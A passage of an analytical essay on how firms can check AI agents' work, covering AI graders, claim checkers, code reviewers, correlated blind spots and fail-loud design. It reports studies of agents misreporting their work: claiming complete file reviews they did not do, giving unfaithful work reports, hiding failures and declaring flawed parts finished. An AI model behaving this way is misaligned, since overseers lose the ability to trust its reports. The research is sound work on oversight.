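This is possible because TasteVal's experiments return clear results quickly. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. They also hid the score on four of the tasks, so that the researcher knew only that a score existed and had to find another way to measure progress. Hiding the score cut the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The efficiency of Opus 4.5, an older model,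 fell from 0.14 times the experts' to 0.057 times.

With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their own scores and would presumably have been slower without them. Still, halving is about what we would expect if much of the models' skill lay in reacting to a score.

In the transcripts, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less able to tell progress from luck. A company has the same problem when it judges an adviser by a few decisions.

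If someone could predict what an experiment would show, they could check a proposal without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. Repeating an experiment can give a slightly different score, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models are about halfway from the accuracy of guessing that the score won't change to this limit. If the trend continues, models will be 90% of the way there by about October 2030, but for now running the experiment is still the reliable check.

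### Choosing which problem to work on

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which is the part of research most like strategy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tries to measure it by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers went on to work on in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The AI proposals matched the human choices far less well than human researchers' own ideas did, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. The models were reasonably good at finding the general directions people were pursuing, but had more trouble turning a direction into the specific approach people then tried.

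This measures how closely proposals resemble the choices researchers made. Researchers follow fashions, and funding and equipment limit what they can try, so those choices weren't necessarily the best ones. A proposal that was better than anything people did that year would count as a miss. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that testing taste requires a reference for which choices are worth making. The best reference would be a record of how valuable each line of work turned out to be, including the ones nobody pursued, but no such record exists.

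### Forecasting contests

Forecasters make judgements about politics, business and technology, and these get a definite score. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, they might submit probabilities for how many cars Tesla will deliver in the first quarter of the year, and the answer is known a few months later.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

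A statistical tie doesn't prove the two sides are equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the best people may still be better than the best bots. A team of all 274 bots also lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so a company would have to know which bots to trust. These contests are also noisy enough that the professionals' 8.9-point lead in late 2024 wasn't statistically significant.

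Other contests support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes abandoning a view he had published a year earlier, that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, but the leaderboard is public. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September.

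This is strong evidence that AI can exercise good judgement about uncertain events, and it weakens the simple claim that models are good only at coding and maths. But a forecast is easier to check than a recommendation, only partly because of the time checking takes. Tesla delivers some number of cars whatever anyone predicted, so every forecast of that number can be scored. The advice to enter Germany is a claim that Germany will do better than the hedge trimmer, and the company sees the result of only the option it chooses.

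### How much strategic work can be checked this way

A company can turn part of the advice it gets from an agent into forecasts. Before it commits the money, it could ask the agent how likely German sales are to reach €2 million in the first year, and how likely the main rival is to cut its prices within six months. If the agent says that sales will probably reach the target and the rival probably won't cut its prices, and the opposite happens in both cases, the company has a reason to reconsider before it has spent the whole budget. Two forecasts are too few to judge the agent, but an agent that makes 50 for every project soon builds up a record. The company would still have to decide how much the forecasts matter to the choice, and accurate forecasts about Germany don't show what the hedge trimmer would have earned.

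Sometimes a company can try both options. A retailer with 40 similar shops can raise a price in 20 of them and compare profits across the two groups after a month. The shops that kept the old price show roughly what would have happened without the change. Online businesses routinely run such comparisons, and an agent that sets prices or chooses advertisements could make 620 decisions in a few weeks. A company can't test a merger this way, because it can't both merge with a rival and stay independent.

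Nobody seems to have measured how much strategic work is frequent enough to check against a track record. If we count decisions, most of a large company's choices probably are, because it sets thousands of prices for every merger it considers. If we count the money at stake, the share is likely to be much smaller. People tend to call a decision strategic when it is large, rare and hard to reverse, and these features prevent a useful track record.

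Similarly, a research laboratory can find out within hours whether an experiment improved a score, but it may take ten years to find out whether the problem was worth working on. TasteVal's results are a good reason to let an agent choose experiments when the score is reliable, but a much weaker reason to let it choose what the laboratory studies.

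## Using AI systems as the checkers

In GDPval, a professional's review took far longer than the agent's attempt. Having a second AI system do the review would save most of the time that delegating takes. The firm would then depend on the AI checker to catch bad attempts, and a checker that resembles the agent may miss the errors the agent makes.

An AI system can grade a whole piece of work, test a single claim in it, or point out a possible flaw for a person to confirm.

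### Grading finished work

OpenAI built GDPval's automated grader from GPT-5. Its agreement with human experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues counted matching verdicts as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and cases when only one of the two graders called a tie as half.

A grader that declared a tie every time would score at least 50%, so a five-point gap makes the AI grader look closer to an expert than it is.

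The experts' disagreements also limit what the figure can show. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, nobody declares a tie, and the experts make their mistakes independently. The experts' 70.8% agreement with each other would then mean that each was right about 82% of the time. The grader's 65.7% agreement with them would mean that it was right about 74% of the time, so it would make nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert. Even a perfect grader would agree with the experts only 82% of the time.

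Experts' mistakes probably aren't independent, though. If experts all give too much credit to attractive slides, they can agree and still be wrong, and a grader that imitates them will be wrong too. Other tasks may have no right answer, since two film editors can reasonably prefer different cuts. The agreement rate doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from an expert's mistake or a difference in taste.

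How well the grader matches experts also depends on whose work it is judging. Experts preferred the human version to GPT-4o's so often that a grader could have matched them roughly 87% of the time by always choosing the human. Experts agreed most with each other, and with the grader, on the work of weak models. Stronger models, which people most want to delegate to, are harder to grade. The grader also matched experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models favour their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could only run code in Python, and had trouble with some fonts and sounds.

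Such a grader can still be useful for comparing models, because many of its mistakes cancel out over 220 tasks. If it is right 74% of the time, two models that should win 40% and 60% of comparisons will appear to win about 45% and 55%. A firm with a single market analysis can't average out the grader's mistakes. It also has no professional's version to compare the analysis with, and if it had one, it wouldn't need the agent's. It could have the grader choose between several attempts by the agent, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-5 pick the best of four, but the best attempt may still be bad.

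Several newer benchmarks give the grader a list of criteria instead. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the Apodex Team's technical report on its agent system, reports results on FrontierFinance, which has 220 questions about investments and 11,543 criteria written by experts, or about 52 per question. The team also built its own benchmark of 97 scientific projects. Fixed rules check the files and numbers, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the points that need a scientific opinion. A project passes only with full marks, and no system passed more than 20.6% of the projects.

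Checking whether a report gives last year's revenue with a source depends much less on taste than judging which of two reports is better. But somebody has to write the criteria. Writing FrontierFinance's criteria at ten minutes each would have taken more than 1,900 hours, or almost nine hours per question, which is too much work for a question that someone asks only once.

### Testing one claim at a time

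The Apodex system, released in August 2026, also uses narrow checks while it works. A lead agent divides a job among other agents and combines their results. The previous version hid the lead agent's working from the reviewers so that they wouldn't adopt its assumptions. The Apodex Team argues that this isn't enough, because a checker that solves the whole problem again can make new mistakes, leaving the lead agent with two doubtful answers instead of one.

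A checker in the new version receives one claim, the evidence for it and any requirement the claim must meet. It tries to prove the claim wrong by looking for a counterexample, consulting a different kind of source, or checking a single name, date, number or formula. If a report says that a trial of the four-day week covered 60 companies, for example, the checker might open the trial's own publication and find that it covered 16. It then sends back the claim, the evidence against it and the correction needed, so the lead agent can reopen that part of the job without touching the rest.

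The Apodex Team compared a single agent with the full team of agents:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent team |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (win rate) | 69.5 | 78.8 |
| FrontierFinance | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| FrontierSearchBench | 57.0 | 69.1 |

The checkers may account for only part of the improvement. The team also splits up the work, explores several approaches at once and uses more computing power, and *Apodex 1.1* gives no separate figure for the checkers' contribution. Zeng and colleagues' web search experiments are better evidence that checkers help, because adding a checker raised accuracy more than a much larger amount of extra searching did.

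Narrow checks also depend on choosing the right claims. In Apodex, the lead agent sends checkers the claims it considers weak, disputed or important to the conclusion. If it is confident about a false claim and underestimates how much depends on it, the claim may never reach a checker. When the system works from an explicit plan, it can't finish until an independent checker has run, but this guarantees only that some check took place. Checking a single claim also can't reveal that something has been left out.

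### Whether models can do cheap checks, and whether they use them

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested how well twelve open models could check answers when checking was easy and when it was hard. One example is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The last digits alone show that the result ends in 7, so an answer of 138 must be wrong. An answer of 137 also ends in 7, so a model has to do more of the sum to reject it.

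The models received the same problems in different forms. A model might have to solve a problem, judge a proposed answer, or solve the problem after seeing a suggested answer from a user or a calculator.

Checking was much easier than solving in a set of logic puzzles, where the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. The smallest model, Ministral-3B, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles, but it rejected about 98% of wrong solutions when it could write out its working. Ten of the other models rejected at least 90%. A model could achieve this by rejecting everything, so Kawada and Kellis also tested models on individual conditions, using a score that penalised rejecting good answers. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing.

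When the models had to give a one-word verdict on a whole solution, ten of the twelve did no better than guessing. The solutions were still easy to check, but the models had to go through the conditions to benefit from that. A firm that asks its AI checker for just a yes or no to save a little computing power may get a worthless answer.

Arithmetic was different because checking an answer properly takes about as much work as finding it. When giving quick verdicts, four of the nine models tested rated the right answer above a wrong one only 56% to 59% of the time. Three of the larger models did so 88% to 93% of the time. When there is no shortcut for checking, an AI checker probably has to be good enough to do the task itself.

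Most worryingly, when the models received a wrong solution to a logic puzzle as a suggestion, they gave it as their final answer 93% to 100% of the time, even if they had rejected the same solution when asked to check it. Qwen3-32B used every wrong solution, although it had rejected all of them as a checker. A model's own rejection measurably reduced its use of wrong answers in only one of five kinds of science problem, a DNA task that was especially easy to check because the model could compare two sequences letter by letter.

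These rates are probably too high for today's best agents, because the models tested were much weaker and most wrote almost no reasoning before using a suggestion. Gemma-4-31B used wrong suggestions 21% of the time on problems where it reasoned for longer, compared with 45% when its reasoning was short. Still, an agent that can recognise an error when asked may not look for it while it works. It is safer to run the check as a separate step and have ordinary software stop the work if the check fails.

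### Pointing out flaws in code

An AI code reviewer can leave the final decision to a person, because a real flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI built from Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer reads every proposed change to OpenAI's own code and comments on possible bugs. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

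OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some flaws in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop reading a tool that is often wrong. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, the value of showing it to a developer is:

p × (cost the comment saves) − (cost of checking it) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. Comments are then worth reading if more than about 15% of them are correct. A reviewer can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as each comment is quick to check and catching a real bug saves a lot of time.

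OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures how many comments were correct, because a developer may ignore a correct comment about something trivial or accept a wrong one, and people who react to comments may not be typical. OpenAI also had people judge the reviewer's comments on open-source code. A reviewer that could read the whole project and run the code caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

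The same underlying model writes code and reviews it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and developers acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is still about as effective on its own model's code. But the comparison covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it leaves out flaws the reviewer missed, such as those that arise when Codex misinterprets a request both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

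In another test, OpenAI limited the reviewer's computing power and measured how many known bugs it still found. Even with little computing power, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones, but its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code as the limit tightened. This could mean that the model has more trouble finding its own mistakes. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged all the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test left out any bugs that the earlier reviewer missed.

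A company can avoid this problem by testing the reviewer on changes that caused damage. According to OpenAI, Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed changes that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each of them. Unlike a count of accepted comments, such a test can show what the reviewer misses.

According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, use of the Copilot reviewer has grown tenfold since its launch in April 2025, and it now accounts for more than a fifth of code reviews on GitHub. Many teams evidently find its comments useful, but if they also treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe, they will merge any flaws the reviewer can't detect. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk.

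### The dispute about shared blind spots

Catalini and colleagues think AI checking will often make people more confident without making the work much safer. In their model, a firm can replace a human check with an AI check whose cost falls as computing power grows, so more tasks appear cheap enough to verify. But if the checker and the agent fail in the same ways, more errors get through than the firm realises. The model represents this with a penalty for correlated errors, which Catalini and colleagues assume is large but don't measure.

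The economist Tom Cunningham is more optimistic. In *LLM verification* (2025), he predicts that documents will routinely come with a checklist completed by several AI models. His example has a column each for Claude, Gemini and GPT, and rows for accurate facts, consistent logic, a new central idea and readable writing. A tax return could come with a check against each tax rule, and a legal memo with a check of its citations. Cunningham thinks AI models may be better at refereeing than at writing, and that good checks would help unknown authors because readers could rely less on reputation.

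The two sides agree about the easiest cases. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs. Cunningham begins with Lean proofs and software tests, and expects the practice to spread from there. Cunningham also distinguishes properties that depend on human judgement, such as readability, from properties that depend on the outside world, such as whether a medical treatment works. The second kind is expensive to verify, so three ticks from AI checkers next to "this treatment works" would be worth much less than three next to "the writing is readable".

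Their disagreement matters most for work such as a market analysis, where there is no proof to check and the models may make the same mistake. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts are bad. If an AI checker misses 20% of the bad ones, 2% of all attempts become undetected errors. If it misses 60% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, the figure rises to 6%.

A firm could easily mistake the second checker for the first. It might test the checker on errors that people planted, find that it catches 80% of them, and conclude that 2% of the agent's work contains an unnoticed error. If the checker catches only 40% of the agent's own errors, the true figure is 6%.

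That mistake would affect decisions about human review. This example uses GDPval's averages and assumes that the checker passes all the good work and that a professional would catch every remaining error. If the checker misses 20% of bad attempts, a further human review is worthwhile when an unnoticed error costs more than about 13 times as much as doing the task. If it misses 60%, the threshold falls to about five times. A firm that believed the miss rate was 20% when it was actually 60% would wrongly skip the review for errors costing between about five and 13 times as much as the task.

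Cunningham's extra columns help only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are bad and each checker misses 20% of them. One checker lets 20 through, while three with independent errors would let through fewer than one on average. But suppose 15 of the bad attempts contain an error that none of the three can detect, and each checker misses about five of the others. Each still misses about 20, but together they let through 15. Extra checkers also add false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of good work, three independent checkers will together flag about 14% of it.

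### How correlated the errors are

There is good evidence that a model has trouble rejecting its own typical mistakes. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, then later suggested to the same model either that answer or another wrong answer about equally far from the truth. All nine models accepted their own typical mistake more often. Gemma-4-31B accepted it 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two large Llama models accepted their own typical mistake about 99% of the time and the other wrong answers about 65% of the time.

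The models in this experiment were shown a suggestion while solving problems, but weren't asked to check it. The effect also ranged from six to 59 percentage points. The results therefore don't give a miss rate for an AI checker, but they make it likely that a checker built from the same model as the agent will catch a smaller share of the agent's errors than of errors planted in a test.

Using a different model as the checker should help, but it doesn't make the errors independent. Iyengar found that different models tend to fail on the same maths problems. Two models can also read the same outdated web page or misunderstand an ambiguous request in the same way. But the overlap in errors is far from complete, since the search checker that Zeng and colleagues tested helped even though it was the same model as the searcher.

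The safest approach is to measure the checker on the agent's real mistakes, which takes a lot of human time. To estimate the miss rate to within about eight percentage points, a firm needs roughly 100 bad attempts. If 10% of attempts are bad, professionals have to review 1,000 to find that many. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes each, this takes about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Spread over 100,000 later tasks, that is about a minute per task, far less than reviewing them all. But a firm with 500 such tasks a year would spend more time measuring the checker than checking a year's tasks by hand, and a new version of the agent or the checker could make the result out of date.

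## Where fail-loud design can make an agent deployable

A firm that can't afford to review every result can still use an agent safely if bad results stop the work before anyone relies on them. How often that happens depends on the kind of work. This table compares seven kinds, roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive:

| Work | Check-to-do ratio | A cheap check settles | It leaves open | How to use an agent |
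|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Almost 0 (checking measured, doing estimated) | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the statement means the right thing | Unattended, once an expert has read the statement |
| Code with tests | About 0.06 if a day's work takes half an hour to review (estimated) | Whether the tested cases work | Untested cases, security, code quality | With review, or unattended if an old program supplies the right answers |
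| Reports of security flaws | Low (estimated) | Whether the program misbehaves | Whether anyone could exploit it, and what other flaws exist | Unattended search, then review of each report and patch |
| Web search and research reports | 0.24 for a short answer (measured in tool calls), near 1 for finding omissions (estimated) | Whether an answer fits the clues, and whether sources exist | Balance and omissions | Short answers with a quick review, reports as drafts |
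| Office work | 0.27 (measured) | File format, matching totals | Errors of content and judgement | With review |
| Legal research and consulting | 0.74 for one narrow court task (measured), 0.8 for finding cases (estimated) | Whether cases and quotations exist | Whether they support the argument, and what is missing | Narrow tasks with review, the rest as drafts |
| Strategic advice | None, because nobody can finish the check before the decision | Arithmetic and facts | Whether another option was better | Drafts, except for frequent choices with a quick score |

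The order is more reliable than the numbers, which come from very different kinds of evidence. For example, the 0.24 from Zeng and colleagues comes from counting an AI model's searches, while the 0.27 comes from comparing people's working times.

The last column depends more on what the quick check leaves unresolved than on the ratio. A software flaw is quick to confirm, but a maintainer still has to judge whether it puts anyone at risk. Office work has a higher ratio than code, but a firm could reasonably let an agent sort invoices unattended if each mistake costs only a few pounds.

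### What can raise the flag

A workflow can flag an error only if something detects it, such as a test, a measurement or a person. Fail-loud design therefore exposes only the errors that a practical check can detect.

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) studied agents that design mechanical parts. An agent read a specification for a part, such as a plate with four holes, and wrote code to build a 3D model of it. The researchers' software then measured the model and compared it with the specification. A crash in the code is a loud error, but a hole of the wrong depth is a silent one if the agent declares the part finished, because the model still looks plausible on screen.

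Four AI models working in one go declared the part finished in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 of the 156 (14.1%) were silent failures. The researchers then had the software send the agent each version's measurements without a verdict. The agent couldn't declare the part finished until it had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to five (3.2%), and the share of "finished" claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%.

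The rule about when an agent may declare success seems to matter a lot. When agents got the same measurements but could finish with an unmeasured last-minute change, 14 parts were silently wrong and only 68% of the claims were correct. Some of these runs took place three months after the others, so the comparison is imperfect.

In one of the five remaining failures, the hole through a metal sleeve should have been 30 mm long but stopped at 15 mm. The agent mentioned this in its final message and declared the part finished anyway. A short program that compared the two numbers would have blocked the part, so it is safer not to let the agent decide whether to stop.

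A stricter rule doesn't help if nobody has thought of the right measurement. The researchers' first set of checks left out several properties, including the depth of some holes. When they added the missing checks and regraded 519 stored attempts, they found 48 silent failures, 17 of which the original checks had passed. No workflow built on the original checks could have flagged those parts. Similarly, if a strategy memo assumes too high a market share in Germany, no check can flag the error until the sales figures arrive.

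### Whether agents notice their own errors

An agent's own doubts could extend the reach of a check, but only if it doubts its bad work more than its good work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After an agent had changed the code, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the change and estimated the probability that it was right:

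| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates hardly separated good work from bad, which is a bigger problem than overconfidence. If an agent always estimated 73% when the true rate was 35%, a firm could adjust the number. But given one successful and one failed change, the reviewers rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Doubts during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of tasks, but by about as much when it was succeeding as when it was failing.

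Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed changes that got an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost. But GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident about good and bad changes alike. Many of SWE-bench Pro's tests are faulty, so some of the "failed" changes may have been correct, and these figures probably overstate the models' overconfidence slightly.

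Newer models still misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by giving them sets of files to review and asking them to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 41% of its incomplete runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

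A more capable agent isn't necessarily more likely to report its failures. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer. The weaker one solved 113 of 361 tasks and reported failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and reported none of its 71 failures. The agents use different models, so greater ability may not be the reason, but a firm that relied on the weaker agent's failure reports would lose them by upgrading to the stronger one.

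Whether an agent reports a failure also depends on how it is prompted for the result. In the tests in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), models reported success in 22.8% of responses even though they could see that an action had failed. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false reports was 85% when the prompt forced a choice and close to zero when it was neutral. An agent should therefore always be able to answer that it couldn't do the task.

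Developers can also train agents to judge their chances of success more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a given task would fail. A firm could use such an agent to send difficult tasks to people, but would still need another way to find bad results among the tasks the agent kept.

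Asking agents to report their doubts may also make their work slightly worse. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as agents had to report more about their uncertainty.

The most encouraging results come from the mechanical parts, where agents could look at measurements before stating their confidence. For three of the four models, confidence then became a better guide to which parts were right. Qwen3.7-Max still reported 100% confidence whether the part was right or wrong.

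### How reliable the agent has to be

Suppose a firm can tolerate at most a share s of results being silently wrong. A result is silently wrong if the attempt is bad, which has probability 1 − w, and the check misses it, which happens to a share 1 − d of bad attempts. The firm therefore needs:

(1 − w)(1 − d) ≤ s, or w ≥ 1 − s/(1 − d)

These are the success rates that the agent needs:

| Share of bad attempts caught (d) | At most 1% silently wrong | At most 5% silently wrong |
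|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 95% |
| 30% | 98.6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% |
| 95% | 80% | Any |

A check that catches 30% of bad attempts barely lowers the success rate the agent needs, while one that catches 95% makes a fairly unreliable agent usable. Estimating the catch rate accurately matters most when the rate is high. If a firm believes its check catches 95% of bad attempts but it catches 90%, an agent with an 80% success rate will produce twice as many silent errors as the firm expects.

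The formula counts silent errors as a share of all attempts. If the firm instead wants at most 1% of the results it accepts to be wrong, the agent must succeed on about 83% of attempts with the check that catches 95% of errors, assuming the check passes all good work.

The tests on mechanical parts show how far a real workflow can be from these targets. Without measurements, 56 of the 156 attempts were bad, and 34 of those were loud because the agent produced no valid shape or didn't claim to have finished, so d was about 61%. With measurements, 35 were bad and 30 of those were loud, so d was about 86%. To keep silent errors below 1%, the agents would have needed to succeed 97.5% of the time without measurements and 93% with them, but they succeeded 64% and 78% of the time.

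It is risky to assume that d will stay the same for a better agent. Without measurements, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 21 of its 39 parts wrong, but 13 of those failures were loud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only four wrong, and all four were silent. If 61% of its failures had been loud, as they were for the four models together, about 4% of its parts would have been silently wrong instead of 10%. Four failures is a very small sample, but a better agent would plausibly stop making the obvious mistakes first.

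The tolerable rate of silent errors and the decision whether to review at all both depend on how much harm a silent error does. A firm can probably accept 100 miscategorized expense claims out of 10,000, but a hospital couldn't accept 100 wrong doses.

### Making the work cheaper to check

The effort needed to check work depends partly on how it is presented. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. If an agent spends two minutes adding page references that save each of 30 readers ten minutes, the readers save five hours in total. A firm can therefore ask an agent for extra material that it would not have asked an employee to prepare.

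Software developers can write the tests before the agent starts. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends tests that do what a customer would do, such as signing up, adding an item to the basket and paying. Osmani also suggests rules that must always hold, such as that an account balance never goes below zero. Software can then try thousands of inputs to break the rule, so the agent can't choose only examples that suit its code. But a shop that charges the wrong sales tax will pass if nobody has written a rule about it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues more generally that even with a perfect automatic check, people still have to decide what they want.

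A firm can also demand a certificate that software can check, such as a Lean proof, though most office work has no equivalent. Anthropic says dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard could compile the result without following any of that work. But people still have to confirm that the formal statements mean the right thing, as with the AI translations of economics papers into Lean that *EconCSLib* (2026) describes. A shared library of definitions that experts have checked would save some of this work.

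Restricting the form of the output makes more of it measurable. Rodrigues and colleagues wrote their specifications so that software could test every requirement, such as a diameter or the position of a hole. But people can disagree about what an exact number refers to, as happened with an L-shaped bracket that had a 60 × 40 mm base and a wall 8 mm thick. The software counted the wall as part of the 40 mm, while the engineer who audited the results added it, making the bracket 48 mm deep. This task accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures across all the workflows tested.

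When a whole task takes too much work to check, it may be possible to split off a part that takes less. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents told developers about the work the agents had done. In one conversation, an agent said its change ensured that the tables in a database would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code was discarding every command that should have created a table. Of 435 sampled reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

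Checking such a report against the record of what the agent did is much easier than judging the software. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that makes this comparison claim by claim. The detector scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, compared with about 80% when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. But an agent can report accurately on a badly designed program, so the developer still has to judge the design.

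Keeping actions reversible reduces the loss from errors and gives people more time to notice them, though it doesn't make the errors easier to find. An agent that tidies a shared drive could move old files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. This protects a file that somebody opens every week, but a contract that nobody needs until next year would be deleted before anyone missed it. Some actions, such as sending a confidential email, can't be undone. As a related precaution, Catalini and colleagues recommend designing agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when people can't oversee them properly.

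Reversing an error also requires someone to notice it in time. In a test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged success message. It reported the task complete without checking the order status, which would have taken very little effort. A real customer might discover the problem only after the return deadline.

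Finally, a firm can check a random sample. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 100 of them wrong. An accountant who checks 200 at random and finds two errors can infer that the error rate is probably between 0.1% and 3.6%. The accountant can correct those two, but the other 98 are among the 9,800 invoices that nobody checked.

The accuracy of the estimated error rate depends mainly on how many invoices the accountant checks, but the share of errors caught depends on the share of invoices checked. Checking 200 out of a million would give almost the same estimate, but would catch only one error in 5,000. In the formula above, checking 2% of results gives a d of at most 0.02, so an agent still needs a success rate of about 99% to keep silent errors below 1%.

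A sample is more useful when mistakes repeat. If both bad invoices have the same problem, such as a misread date, the accountant can search the other 9,800 for it. The firm can also stop the agent if the error rate rises. Neither response helps with a one-off error in the only contract that matters, or with errors the accountant wouldn't recognise.

### A model of work that nobody can afford to check

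None of these methods makes it affordable to check whether a company should enter the German market. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will hand such work to agents anyway. Their model has two cost curves:

Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good. A long delay makes verification expensive even if reading the work takes only an hour, because the expert remains responsible for the result until the outcome is known. Experience helps an expert judge sooner but also raises the expert's wage, and the wage may rise faster than the time needed to judge falls.

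A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to verify the result if that costs less than its budget for checking. This gives four zones:

| | Verification affordable | Verification unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Mathematical proofs belong in the Safe Industrial Zone. Catalini and colleagues describe corporate strategy as too expensive to audit, so it moves into the Runaway Risk Zone once agents can produce it cheaply.

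Firms use agents in that zone because they save on wages immediately, while much of the harm falls on other people or appears years later. In the model, the smaller the share of the harm a firm has to pay for, the less it spends on checking, and it spends almost nothing if that share is close to zero. Firms also check too little because checking produces tools and knowledge that help their competitors. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance.

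They expect the problem to grow, because computing power makes automation cheaper while junior staff lose the routine work that would have made them experts. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, cites a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The fall fits the prediction but doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

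The gap grows largely because the model's formula for the cost to automate includes computing power and its formula for the cost to verify does not, so more computing power can lower only the first cost. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". The model is less rigid, because better monitoring tools can shorten the feedback delay and simulated practice can add experience. It also allows for AI checkers, but with the large assumed penalty for shared blind spots.

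Part of the result also depends on how execution is defined. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes measurable, such as passing a unit test. By that definition, the Lean kernel's check of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts as execution, and human verification covers only what machines can't yet check. So human verification will always look like the bottleneck, even if machines take over most of the checking.

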